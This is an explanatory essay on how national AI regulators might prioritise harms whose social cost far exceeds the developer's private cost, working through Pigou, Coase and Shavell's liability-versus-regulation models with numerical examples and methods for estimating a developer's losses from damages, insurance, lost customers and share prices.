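# Choosing where national AI regulators should act: harms whose costs fall on the public rather than on developers

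## The principle and the ideas behind it

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) with small staffs and incomplete knowledge of the technology, so they cannot monitor every way it might cause harm. One principle for setting priorities is that a national regulator should concentrate on incidents that would do far more damage to society than to the company that built the AI system. A national regulator is a country's public body with power to set, check or enforce rules on AI. The principle rests on an old argument in economics that companies have good reason to prevent accidents they will have to pay for, but less reason to prevent those that mostly harm other people. The usual examples of such incidents are national security threats, meaning dangers to a country's population, critical infrastructure or defence, such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack.

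Suppose a company's subscription chatbot gives a customer wrong answers about a tax form. The customer loses an afternoon and perhaps pays a penalty. She can complain, cancel, ask for a refund or sue, and if the errors are common, other customers leave too. Much of the harm therefore falls on the company as lost revenue, so it has a commercial reason to fix the chatbot even if no regulator intervenes.

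Now suppose an attacker uses a model to find a flaw in the software that runs a power grid, and shuts the grid down for a week. Food spoils, factories stop, and hospitals run low on generator fuel. Hardly any of the people who lose power have a contract with the developer, and most have never used its product. The developer would lose some customers and face some lawsuits, but those losses need not be proportional to the damage. Parts of the industry might even gain. *Who Pays?*, a study of AI-powered cyberattacks by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists companies that sell defences among the expected winners, and presents Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as both the largest threat to cybersecurity and the main supplier of the remedy.

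The *social cost* of an incident is its total cost to everyone, including the developer. The *private cost* is the part the developer bears through damages, fines, insurance premiums, lost sales and lost company value. The *cost gap* is the social cost minus the private cost, and it is small for the chatbot and enormous for the grid. Economists use the word *externality* for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that produced it. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil applies the word to AI because training and deploying advanced systems puts third parties at risk, and deals between developers and customers don't take those third parties into account.

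*Care* is whatever a developer spends or gives up to make an incident less likely or less harmful, including testing, security staff, and the sales it forgoes by delaying a release by a month. A company that considers only its own finances will keep adding care as long as another dollar of it saves at least a dollar of expected private cost, but the public would want it to continue until another dollar saves only a dollar of expected social cost. A company that bears eight cents of each dollar of harm will therefore stop far too early, even without malice or miscalculation.

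The principle selects harms by the gap between their cost to society and their cost to the developer, not simply by their size. If a fire destroyed a developer's own $10 billion data centre, nearly all of the loss would fall on the developer and its insurers, who already have reason to prevent fires without an AI regulator. An incident that cost hospitals $500 million and the developer $20 million would deserve far more of a regulator's time. The gap is the difference between the two costs rather than their ratio, so a fake image that costs a stranger $200 and the developer nothing has a gap of only $200, even though the ratio is infinite. Harms outside national security, such as fraud and discrimination, can also have large gaps, so the principle does not settle in advance which subjects a regulator will cover.

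### From Pigou to frontier AI

The English economist Arthur Cecil Pigou gave the argument its classic form in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples was a railway whose engines throw sparks into the woods beside the line. If the railway does not compensate the owners, its accounts leave out part of the cost of running trains, so it runs more of them and takes fewer precautions than it would if it paid. Pigou proposed that the state tax activities that harm outsiders and subsidise those that benefit them.

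Ronald Coase attacked this idea in 1960, and two of his objections matter for AI. As LPE Project's *Is Climate Change an Externality* recounts, Coase asked how a government could find the "optimal" level of pollution when it does not know how much people value their own health. He also held that both parties cause the damage, since smoke harms only those who live near the chimney. Like the chimney's neighbour, a grid operator that leaves known flaws in its software contributes to the damage, and it could perhaps have prevented a blackout more cheaply than the AI developer. This is a fair point that a regulator looking only at developers would miss. But it does not solve the problem, because Coase's alternative to taxation was bargaining between the parties, and the millions of people who depend on a grid cannot negotiate a price for the risk with an AI company beforehand.

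LPE Project also reports an objection from the political theorist Alyssa Battistoni, who thinks Pigou made a moral judgment without acknowledging it when he treated pollution as bad but passed no such judgment on other goods. Anyone who adds up a social cost has to decide what counts as a harm. National security threats are convenient examples partly because almost nobody disputes that a week without electricity is a harm.

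Steven Shavell formally modelled the comparison between lawsuits and public rules in the 1980s, and writers on AI took up the reasoning in the 2020s, including some who generally distrust regulation. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a microeconomics teacher, argues that even staunch advocates of free markets should worry about where markets are leading if they believe smarter-than-human AI could threaten human existence. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock class risks to national security, democratic stability and social order as "precisely the kinds of externalities that markets handle poorly". They grant that frontier developers, the companies training the most capable models, have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin their reputations and prompt regulators to act against them. But they argue that competition works against those reasons.

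The most quoted recent version of the argument comes from Dean Ball, who made it in 2026 while at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He has since joined OpenAI to work on frontier policy (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). Ball calls catastrophic risks massive negative externalities, "often dwarfing the balance sheet of any individual firm". He imagines that Anthropic releases a model and a malicious user carries out a cyberattack with it, doing $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was then worth about $800 billion, and a court could not extract more than the company had, so Ball concludes that there is "little incentive" to avoid such a disaster if avoiding it costs real money today. Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* when it could not pay the full damages a court might award, and the threat of a lawsuit deters such a company less.

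Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes Ball's passage and agrees with its structure but disputes the word "little". Baker gives the $5 trillion event a 1 in 10,000 chance, so its expected cost to society is $500 million. He assumes the company is bankrupt once claims reach $400 billion, since much of its $800 billion value is goodwill that would vanish. Further damage costs the company nothing, so its own expected loss is $40 million. This is a real incentive, but only 8% of the incentive the public would want the company to have.

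Baker then assumes that spending on safety has diminishing returns, with each $20 million cutting the risk roughly tenfold. The company stops spending after $13.3 million, when its own expected loss has fallen to $8.7 million. Society's expected loss is still about $109 million. (Baker's figure is $122 million, which seems to include the money already spent.) Spending another $22 million on safety would save the public about $100 million, but the company would see only $8 million of that saving, so it doesn't spend the money.

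Baker made up the example's probability and rate of return, and other values could make the shortfall much larger or almost nothing. Whatever the values, as long as the damage can exceed what the company is able to lose, a company guided by its own losses has less reason to take care than the public would like. The example is also optimistic in assuming that a court would hold the developer liable for all the damage the attacker did.

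Oxford Law Blogs (2025) adds that frontier developers also underinvest in safety because they are racing one another and because regulation moves more slowly than the technology. Racing discourages caution because a company that delays a release may lose customers to a rival that does not.

*Liability*, a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, is the most direct way to return a cost to the company that caused it. *Regulation* sets public rules that a company must follow whether or not harm has happened. Plaintiffs are already using liability law against AI companies. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counted a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths, mental distress and public nuisance that ChatGPT had allegedly contributed to. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several suits against AI providers, told Axios that existing consumer-protection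 and product-liability law can do much to hold AI companies responsible while legislators argue.

Clarkson may well be right about harms of that size, and under the principle a regulator should then spend its time elsewhere. The dispute is about catastrophes. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, argues that a single failure of a powerful model could cause more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer can absorb, and proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays even if nobody proves it was careless. Strict liability would make cases easier to win, but it would not give the company more money to pay damages, so Ball's problem would remain. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, also wants companies to pay for the damage they do, and objects to commentators who treat liability as a reason to do without regulation.

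### Why a regulator has to choose

Regulation costs money, so a government can't simply regulate everything with a positive cost gap. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal institute that tests advanced models, had a budget of less than $10 million in the spring of 2026, according to Dean Ball's post *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*. The post is about Mythos, an Anthropic model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. CAISI belongs to a standards agency with no regulatory role, so it is a state-run testing institute and not a regulator in the sense used above. By Ball's account, testing for dangerous hacking ability alone might already be too much for any US government agency, and the number of risks to test for will grow.

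Money would not solve the shortage of knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. A regulator that covers fewer dangers can study each more closely, which eases the dilemma slightly but does not remove it.

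Rules also deprive the public of the benefits of products that are delayed or abandoned. Externalities include benefits as well as harms, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence law for AI partly because it is more sensitive to the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. Ball points out that Mythos did not create the flaws it finds, and that the software companies with access to it can repair them, including flaws that hostile governments may already have been secretly exploiting. A rule that kept such a model from defenders would reduce one harm to the public but leave more of these flaws unrepaired.

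A cost gap does not prove that officials will do better than companies, either. Ball observes that governments sometimes find flaws in software and keep them secret for espionage, which gives them an interest in insecure software that no other legitimate organisation has. In a talk on extinction risk published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister and economist Andrew Leigh argued that governments as well as markets are likely to invest too little in prevention, because much of the benefit goes to future generations and other countries. By that reasoning, a national regulator has its own cost gap, because it answers to one country's present voters, while a pandemic would also harm people elsewhere.

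Bengio and colleagues used a different criterion to narrow the 2026 edition of their report. They covered only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capability, and dropped the bias, environmental, privacy and copyright questions that the 2025 edition had covered. They reasoned that uncertainty is greatest at the frontier and that other bodies, such as a United Nations panel, look at the wider questions. But an old risk can have a much larger cost gap than a new one, so their list cannot replace the comparison of costs.

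Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, comes closer to the principle in a June 2026 interview published by the Council, *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*. He says that American policymakers are trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals conflict. He credits the Biden administration with seeing the danger early but faults it for settling for voluntary arrangements. The Trump administration undid those arrangements. When Mythos appeared in April 2026, the administration had nothing to build on and improvised, restricting one company's model but not a rival's. Mallaby would have a federal authority conduct compulsory tests of every frontier model before release and block any that gave advice on building a bioweapon, carrying out a cyberattack or manipulating a dam to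 flood a city.

Mallaby argues by analogy with existing government checks on aircraft and medicines, but all three dangers would fall overwhelmingly on people who never dealt with the developer. Such a short list should ease the trilemma, since the great majority of AI products would face no requirements. It helps less with frontier models, because a compulsory test holds back the whole model, including its harmless and protective uses, even if the testers are looking for only three dangers. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, a reply to Ball, Stout (2026) similarly objects to oversight of entire systems because security depends on defensive tools spreading widely, which central approval slows. Stout would rather target access to the dangerous capabilities, and suggests that providers might watch for anomalous use and check the identity of customers who want the most sensitive ones, much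 as banks do with their customers.

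## When liability leaves too little care: a model with numbers

A regulator choosing where to act needs to know where the threat of a lawsuit already makes companies careful enough. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) frames this question as a comparison of two sums, one for society and one for the firm.

Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, measures care in dollars and calls it x. An accident happens with probability p(x), which falls as the firm spends more, though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. If the accident happens, it does harm h. Society's total cost is the care plus the expected harm:

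x + p(x)h

The best level of care makes this total as small as possible, so firms that could do more harm ought to spend more.

A firm that faces only the threat of lawsuits does a different sum. Let y stand for its assets and q for the probability that victims sue once harm has happened. The firm cannot pay out more than it owns, so a suit costs it either h or y, whichever is smaller:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

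In this model, an accident has a social cost of h and an average private cost of q · min(h, y). If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, the two costs are equal and liability alone produces the right amount of care. Otherwise the firm spends too little on care. Baker's calculation about Anthropic used the same reasoning with q equal to 1, so the shortfall in that case came entirely from the limit on assets.

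A firm's care rises with the harm it could do, but only until the harm reaches the value of its assets. In Ramakrishnan's AI example, a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

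Regulation avoids this problem because a firm must meet the standard before it may operate, whatever its assets and whether or not anyone would sue. However, Shavell assumes that a regulator knows how risks vary across an industry but not how much harm any particular firm would do, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard is the level of care that suits a firm of average risk. Safer firms then spend too much on care, and more dangerous firms spend too little.

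Regulation therefore does better than liability when q or y is low, or when firms are so alike that one standard fits them all. Liability does better when victims usually sue, firms can pay, and risks differ in ways only the firms can see.

It is often best to use both regulation and liability. Suppose firms must meet a safety standard and are also liable for harm. If the regulator lowers the standard slightly, only the safest firms respond, because the more dangerous ones already exceed it for fear of lawsuits. So the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability. This saves the safest firms some wasted spending without making the most dangerous ones less careful. Regulation is unnecessary if every victim sues and every firm can pay, and liability adds nothing if the threat of lawsuits is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard.

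### Shavell's numerical example

Shavell illustrates this with an industry in which an accident would do $10,000 of harm at some firms, $11,000 at others, and so on up to $100,000, with equal numbers of firms at each level. A firm that spends x dollars on care has an accident with probability e^(−0.1x), so every $10 of care cuts the probability by about 63%. The ideal spending on care ranges from about $69 for firms whose accidents would do the least harm to $92 for those whose accidents would do the most. A regulator working alone would require every firm to spend $86.12.

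The table shows the average cost per firm (care plus expected harm) for Shavell's three combinations of assets and chance of suit. The standards are Shavell's figures, and the average costs follow from the formula. If every firm took ideal care, the average would be $94.62.

| Assets and chance of suit | Liability alone | Regulation alone | Best standard alongside liability | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
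| $80,000 and 90% | $94.73 | $96.13 | $70.00 | $94.73 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $96.17 | $96.13 | $76.00 | $96.04 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $99.44 | $96.13 | $86.12 | $96.13 |

When firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, liability comes within 11 cents of the ideal. Adding a $70 standard changes the behaviour of only the few firms that would do less than about $13,000 of harm, and saves about a tenth of a cent per firm. With assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of suit, Shavell reports that liability alone beats regulation alone, but under the formula they almost tie, with regulation four cents cheaper. Using both is better than using either alone. Regulation alone is the best choice only with assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of suit. In that case, fear of lawsuits would lead no firm to spend more than about $80, so none would go beyond the $86.12 standard.

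Shavell then supposes that each firm knows one part of the harm it might do, between $0 and $90,000, and that only the regulator knows another part, common to all firms, which is $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Each firm has assets of $80,000, and the chance of suit is 90%. If the common part is $20,000, the firms underestimate the danger, and the best standard alongside liability is $81. If it is $10,000, the best standard falls to $70. If it is zero, the firms are already more cautious than they need to be, and the regulator should set no standard. A government could be in a similar position with AI if its intelligence agencies knew that a hostile group was planning an attack, while the developer knew better than any official what its model could do.

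### The same sums for an AI developer

The following figures are illustrative, not estimates. Let the probability of an incident be p(x) = p0 · e^(−x/c), where p0 is the probability if the developer takes no care and c is the spending that cuts it by about 63%. Ideal care is then c · ln(p0h/c), where ln is the natural logarithm. The developer's choice follows the same formula with q · min(h, y) in place of h, or is zero if the result is negative.

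The first example is a catastrophe that would do $1,000 billion of harm. Its probability without care is 1%, c is $0.5 billion, the developer has assets of $100 billion, and the chance of a successful suit is 50%. Ideal care would cost about $1.5 billion and reduce the probability to 0.05%. The developer spends nothing on care. It would lose an average of $50 billion if the catastrophe happened, so a 1% chance has an expected cost to it of $500 million, and its first dollar of care would save it only one dollar. Society bears an expected cost of $10 billion, compared with $2 billion under ideal care, including the cost of the care and the remaining expected harm.

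Now suppose an accident would do $1 billion of harm and has a 50% probability if the same developer takes no care. Let c be $10 million and the chance of suit be 90%. The ideal spending on care is about $39 million, and the developer spends about $38 million. The total cost to society is only about $60,000 higher than with ideal care.

A regulator's mistakes also matter far less in the catastrophe example. If it required $3 billion of care, twice the ideal, society's total cost would be about $3 billion, still $7 billion less than if the developer were left alone. If it required $60 million of care against the $1 billion accident, about 50% more than the ideal, society would be $12 million worse off than with no rule. So a regulator that knows much less than the developer can still do good where lawsuits are a weak threat, but it can easily do harm where developers already have strong reason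 to fear them.

The formula only just puts the developer's spending at zero. If victims were certain to sue, it would spend about $350 million. If it had $800 billion in assets and the chance of suit stayed at 50%, it would spend about $1 billion. Both amounts are still below the ideal, but the case for a regulator depends on how much developers can actually lose, and the formula may omit some of those losses.

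In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) objects that the standard judgment-proof model counts only a firm's current assets and leaves out future profits, the privileges a firm gives up in bankruptcy, and things managers value besides money. Trout suggests that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not run OpenAI and xAI much differently if the law made each company keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

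The formula can also include future profits. If the catastrophe would destroy $50 billion of them whether or not anyone sued, the developer would stand to lose $100 billion on average and would spend about $350 million, less than a quarter of the ideal. Trout's figure of $20 billion is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, so we can learn little from the thought experiment about disasters fifty times larger. Trout also accepts that the judgment-proof effect exists, and cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of it.

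But Trout thinks other pressures matter more. AI developers race for market share. They can also copy one another's safety research, so each has less reason to pay for its own. A serious accident at one company would also damage the reputation of the whole industry, and that company has little reason to consider the harm to the others. These pressures could reduce care even at a developer rich enough to pay every claim.

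Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that limited assets can also make care slightly cheaper. If a lawsuit would take everything a firm has left, money the firm has already spent on care would otherwise have gone to the victims. The firm therefore saves a little on each dollar of care, but the saving shrinks as the accident becomes less likely. In the catastrophe example, the saving is half a cent per dollar, enough to raise the developer's care from zero to about $2.5 million.

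Assuming that a single firm causes each accident is a more serious simplification, because it ignores Coase's point about shared causes. If a developer and a company that built a product on its AI model act separately and split the damages, each bears only part of the harm. Shavell shows that strict liability then gives both too little reason to take care.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models whether developers or the businesses that operate AI systems should pay when a system produces harmful falsehoods. In the model, making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system, and the best arrangement may change as the technology develops.

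### Four questions to ask about a harm

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors for choosing between lawsuits and rules, which a regulator can apply to any harm from AI: whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, who knows more about the risk, and what each system would cost to run. The first two largely determine the size of the cost gap, and the last two determine whether a regulator could close it at a reasonable price.

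A regulator compares a firm's assets with the harm to judge whether the firm could pay, but the firm's incentives also depend on the liability rule. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives a firm at risk of bankruptcy better incentives than strict liability, because a developer that takes reasonable precautions may owe nothing. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk of that harm, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. The comprehensive programme is best for society, with a total expected cost of $400 million against about $2 billion for the basic one.

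Under strict liability the developer would choose the basic programme, which costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk of losing $5 billion, for an expected cost of $60 million. Under negligence law, if courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose that instead, because $50 million with no liability is cheaper than $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would still do better to choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. It would need about $30 billion in assets before the comprehensive programme became its cheapest choice. This fits a general result in Shavell's 2005 survey that negligence law can still produce proper care when assets fall slightly short of the harm, but not when they fall far short.

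A developer already facing ruin may have even worse incentives. Ramakrishnan points out that between a disaster and the court's judgment, the developer may take new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. If this fails, it loses little, because it was probably going bankrupt anyway.

Victims may not sue when they can't trace the harm to its source, when it appears only years later, or when each person's loss is too small to justify a case. Trout expects developers would often escape liability for harm from many AI agents interacting, since it would be hard to show what caused it. Courts can make up for a low chance of suit by raising damages. If victims sue half the time over a $1 billion harm, damages of $2 billion bring the firm's average payment back to $1 billion, provided the firm has $2 billion.

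A low chance of being sued matters less when the victims are customers, like the chatbot user with the tax form, because they can switch to a competitor. Trout notes that the risk of losing customers puts less pressure on developers when customers cannot tell how safe a product is.

Shavell points out that the owner of a tree knows far more than any official about whether it might fall on the neighbour's garage, whereas officials can easily learn how to pasteurise milk and require every dairy to do it. Frontier AI looks more like the tree, since much of the leading expertise and the latest information is inside the companies, and this knowledge advantage, taken alone, favours liability.

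But liability can also discourage a company from learning about its own risks. Ramakrishnan explains that a developer that investigates a danger and records what it finds gives plaintiffs evidence that it knew about the danger, which may expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks, and concludes that government bodies or neutral experts should check that developers are investigating properly. A regulator can require testing and disclosure before it understands the technology better than the developer does, and the results can help it catch up.

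A corrective tax of the kind Pigou proposed would be easier for firms to pay than damages. In Shavell's example, a firm with $100,000 in assets has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. The firm could not pay for all the harm, but it could pay a tax of $10,000, equal to the expected harm. To set such a tax for an AI catastrophe, however, the government would still need to know the probability of the catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about that.

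Liability is generally cheaper to run than regulation. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not any harm occurs, while courts have work to do only when it does. In the numerical example with assets of $80,000, about three firms in 10,000 have an accident. If each accident costs $200 in legal work, liability costs six cents per firm. (Shavell's working paper prints 18 cents.) Random inspections would lower the cost of regulation, but getting it down to a few cents per firm would be hard.

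This advantage grows as accidents become rarer, so it is largest for catastrophes, but it should rarely be decisive there. In the AI catastrophe example, good regulation would save society about $8 billion, far more than the cost of a $100 million inspection office. In the $1 billion accident example, it would save $60,000, barely enough to pay one inspector.

### Choosing how to rank the harms

Even with good answers to all four questions, a regulator needs a rule for ranking harms. It could rank them by the ratio of social to private cost, by the cost gap, by the expected cost gap (the gap multiplied by how often incidents happen), or by the harm that each dollar of regulation would avoid. Each rule can put a different harm first, as in the table below, which again uses invented figures.

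| Harm | Social cost | Private cost | Expected frequency | Ratio | Cost gap | Expected gap per year | Harm avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning scam | $100,000 | $10 | 1,000 a year | 10,000 | $99,990 | $100 million | $0.40 |
| Engineered pandemic | $5,000 billion | $100 billion | Once in 10,000 years | 50 | $4,900 billion | $490 million | $2.50 |
| Attack on a power grid | $200 billion | $10 billion | Once in 100 years | 20 | $190 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.00 |
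| Faulty hospital software | $1 billion | $200 million | Once in 5 years | 5 | $800 million | $160 million | $10.00 |

The last column assumes that the regulator could spend $50 million a year to prevent a fifth of the scams, $100 million to halve the chance of a pandemic, $400 million to cut the chance of a grid attack by 40%, or $5 million to cut the chance of a hospital failure by a quarter.

The ratio is the worst guide, since it ranks scams first only because the developer loses almost nothing from each scam. The last column shows that the scam programme would cost more than twice what it saved.

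The cost gap doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability, so it is useful for drawing up a first list of dangers, particularly new ones with no record of past incidents. But ranking by it alone would always put the worst imaginable disaster first, however unlikely.

The expected gap comes closest to Shavell's model, because it measures the part of the expected harm that the developer has no financial reason to prevent. But it depends heavily on the estimate of probability. If a pandemic were expected once every 2,500 years instead of once every 10,000, its expected gap would be $1.96 billion and it would rank above the grid attack. Nobody can measure such small probabilities that precisely, so a regulator should test whether its ranking of harms holds across a range of estimates.

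Harm avoided per dollar is the most useful of the four for deciding how to spend a fixed budget, but the regulator should count only harm that firms would not have prevented anyway. In the $1 billion accident example, the developer would cut expected harm from $500 million to about $11 million for its own reasons. A rule requiring ideal care would cut it to $10 million, so the rule would avoid only about $1 million of harm, not $490 million. The rule would also require about $1 million in extra care, which the regulator should subtract from the benefits, whoever pays for it.

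When programmes are large, funding them in order of harm avoided per dollar can also fail to avoid the most harm. Suppose the regulator has $405 million. If it follows that order, it pays for the hospital and pandemic programmes, avoids $300 million of harm, and has too little left for the grid programme. If it pays for the hospital and grid programmes instead, it spends the whole budget and avoids $850 million of harm.

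A regulator could reasonably use the cost gap to find candidates and the expected gap, calculated for a range of probabilities, to decide which to study closely. It can then compare whole sets of programmes that fit its budget and choose the set that saves society the most.

None of these measures shows who suffers. In *Advice on Guidance*, a review of draft US government guidance on regulatory analysis, Blomquist recommends estimating how policies affect particular groups as well as their overall efficiency. If most victims of voice-cloning scams were elderly people with few savings, a government might decide to run the scam programme even at 40 cents of harm avoided per dollar. Its reason would then be concern for the victims rather than the size of the cost gap.

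## Estimating what an incident would cost the developer

To calculate a cost gap for a real company, a regulator needs the private cost of an incident, which no company publishes, so the regulator has to add up its parts. These are the damages and fines the developer would pay, less whatever its insurers cover, and the profit it would lose when customers left. If the incident brought the company down, they also include all the profit it would have earned afterwards. A simpler method is to use the fall in the company's market value instead of this sum, because investors set the price by guessing at all these items together. Adding a $20 billion fall in value to the $20 billion in damages that caused it would count the same loss twice.

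### Damages and fines

Expected damages are the likely award multiplied by the chance that victims sue and win. Past settlements give a sense of scale. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI incidents with what companies tell their investors, reports that Meta settled an Illinois privacy case over face recognition for $650 million.

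Allmendinger and colleagues also list the largest fines that some European authorities can impose. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine an online service up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue. The European Commission can fine a very large online platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and the European Union's AI Act allows up to 7% for the practices it prohibits. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $67 billion, and a 7% fine would be about $4.7 billion. The maximum fine depends on revenue, not harm, so it would be the same whether an incident did $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion.

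An estimate will be too high if it treats the maximum fine as the likely one, or assumes a court would hold the developer responsible for whatever an attacker did with its model. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges should perhaps dismiss many negligence claims over widely beneficial capabilities early, so that fear of lawsuits does not keep useful models off the market. If judges did this, a developer whose model helped an attacker find a software flaw might owe nothing.

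Estimates can also be too low. Several countries may fine the same company for the same incident, juries may add punitive damages, and a developer may have promised to cover other people's losses. Sellers found such promises, with no upper limit, in the document Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

### Insurance

If an insurer pays a $50 million claim, the developer's cost is the part it agreed to bear plus any rise in its later premiums. A regulator should therefore subtract what the policy would pay and add the extra premiums, so it needs to read the policy. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the limit for a single claim is often far below the limit for the whole policy. Suppose a technology company has a limit of $5 million per claim, and a data breach leads its customers to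 file 50 lawsuits. The insurer owes at most $5 million in total, because the lawsuits arose from one failure and so count as one claim.

According to Trout, insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most AI harms seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots, although insurers have started to write exclusions for AI. Those policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, which include much of what worries national security officials. Ordinary insurance therefore lowers a developer's private cost from a modest accident but has little effect on its private cost from a catastrophe. It can also make companies less careful to prevent modest accidents, unless the insurer charges less to those that take more precautions.

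A regulator that assumes insurance will pay in full may underestimate the developer's cost. Sellers reports that insurance did not cover all of Anthropic's copyright settlement. The company also warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the losses might exceed insurers' expertise. A regulator may overestimate the cost if it assumes that a policy that never mentions AI pays nothing, because American courts tend to favour the policyholder when the wording is ambiguous.

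### Lost customers

To estimate the profit lost when customers leave, a regulator would multiply the annual revenue from customers likely to leave by the number of years they would stay away and by the profit margin on that revenue. Losing 1% of Anthropic's revenue for a year would reduce sales by about $670 million, but profit would fall by less because the company would no longer pay for the computing power those customers used. The estimate will be too high if every rival has the same fault, because customers would have no better alternative, and too low if it ignores potential customers who would have signed up later.

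Lawsuits can add to these losses by revealing facts that customers would not otherwise learn. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that companies are deterred more by the damage litigation does to their reputation than by the money they have to pay. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges in its suit that OpenAI rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. Such a claim can damage a company whatever the final award. But companies can also settle to keep damaging facts out of court. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the plant's owner sued its manufacturer, and embarrassing evidence about both began to emerge. Trout recounts that other nuclear operators pressed the two companies to settle, and they abruptly did.

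Competition gives a developer a reason to stop its chatbot from making things up, because doing so would win business. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this pressure in a market where one developer sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a penalty, while the developer pays nothing directly.

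In the model, the developer first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each business over the price of access. Each business may add safety training of its own, and finally they compete for consumers. A business that uses the model has a cost per unit sold of:

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the developer uses and k is the amount the business adds. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the developer's general data suit the business's task. The parameter b is the cost of accidents, β is how quickly more data prevents them, and a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model.

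Each business adds data until any further data would cost more than it saves. Its total level of safety is then (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where A is how strongly its profit depends on its costs and λ is the price of data. If β is 1, doubling the cost of accidents raises the level of safety by about 41%. When the developer does more training, the businesses do less, but the total level of safety never falls.

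The developer invests in safety even though it bears none of the accident costs, because businesses will pay more for a safer model. But it has to share the benefit with them when they bargain over the price, so it may invest too little. Under the formulas, if the developer charges a flat subscription, gets half of the benefit, and ρ is one half, it uses only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry as a whole, as long as the businesses still do some training of their own. The businesses, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer service also takes sales from their rivals.

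Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard would not lower investment and could raise it, but that a very strict one might slow the adoption of AI or drive the developer out of the market. These findings do not apply to catastrophes, which Tsoy explicitly excludes. Tsoy's model covers small errors that become steadily rarer as a developer adds training data. More importantly for the cost gap, accidents affect the developer only through the price its customers will pay, and that price reflects only the losses customers bear themselves. If an attacker used the same language model to black out a distant city, the travel agencies would bear none of the loss and so would have no reason to pay the developer less.

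### Lost company value

For a listed company, economists can estimate the cost of an incident from the company's share price. They work out how the shares would have moved with the rest of the market that day, and attribute any further fall to news of the incident. If a $2 trillion company's shares fall by 3% when economists would have expected a 1% fall, the incident seems to have cost its owners about $40 billion.

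An estimate based on the fall in the developer's share price is too high if other bad news arrived on the same day or investors panicked. It is too low if the news leaked earlier or investors had already allowed for the danger. Evidence about AI incidents is thin, but it suggests that investors allow for some dangers in advance. Jiang and colleagues, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. A small fall may therefore mean that the incident cost the developer little, or that shareholders had taken the loss when they first heard of the danger. A regulator should also leave out any fall in rivals' shares, which is part of the social cost but not of the developer's private cost.

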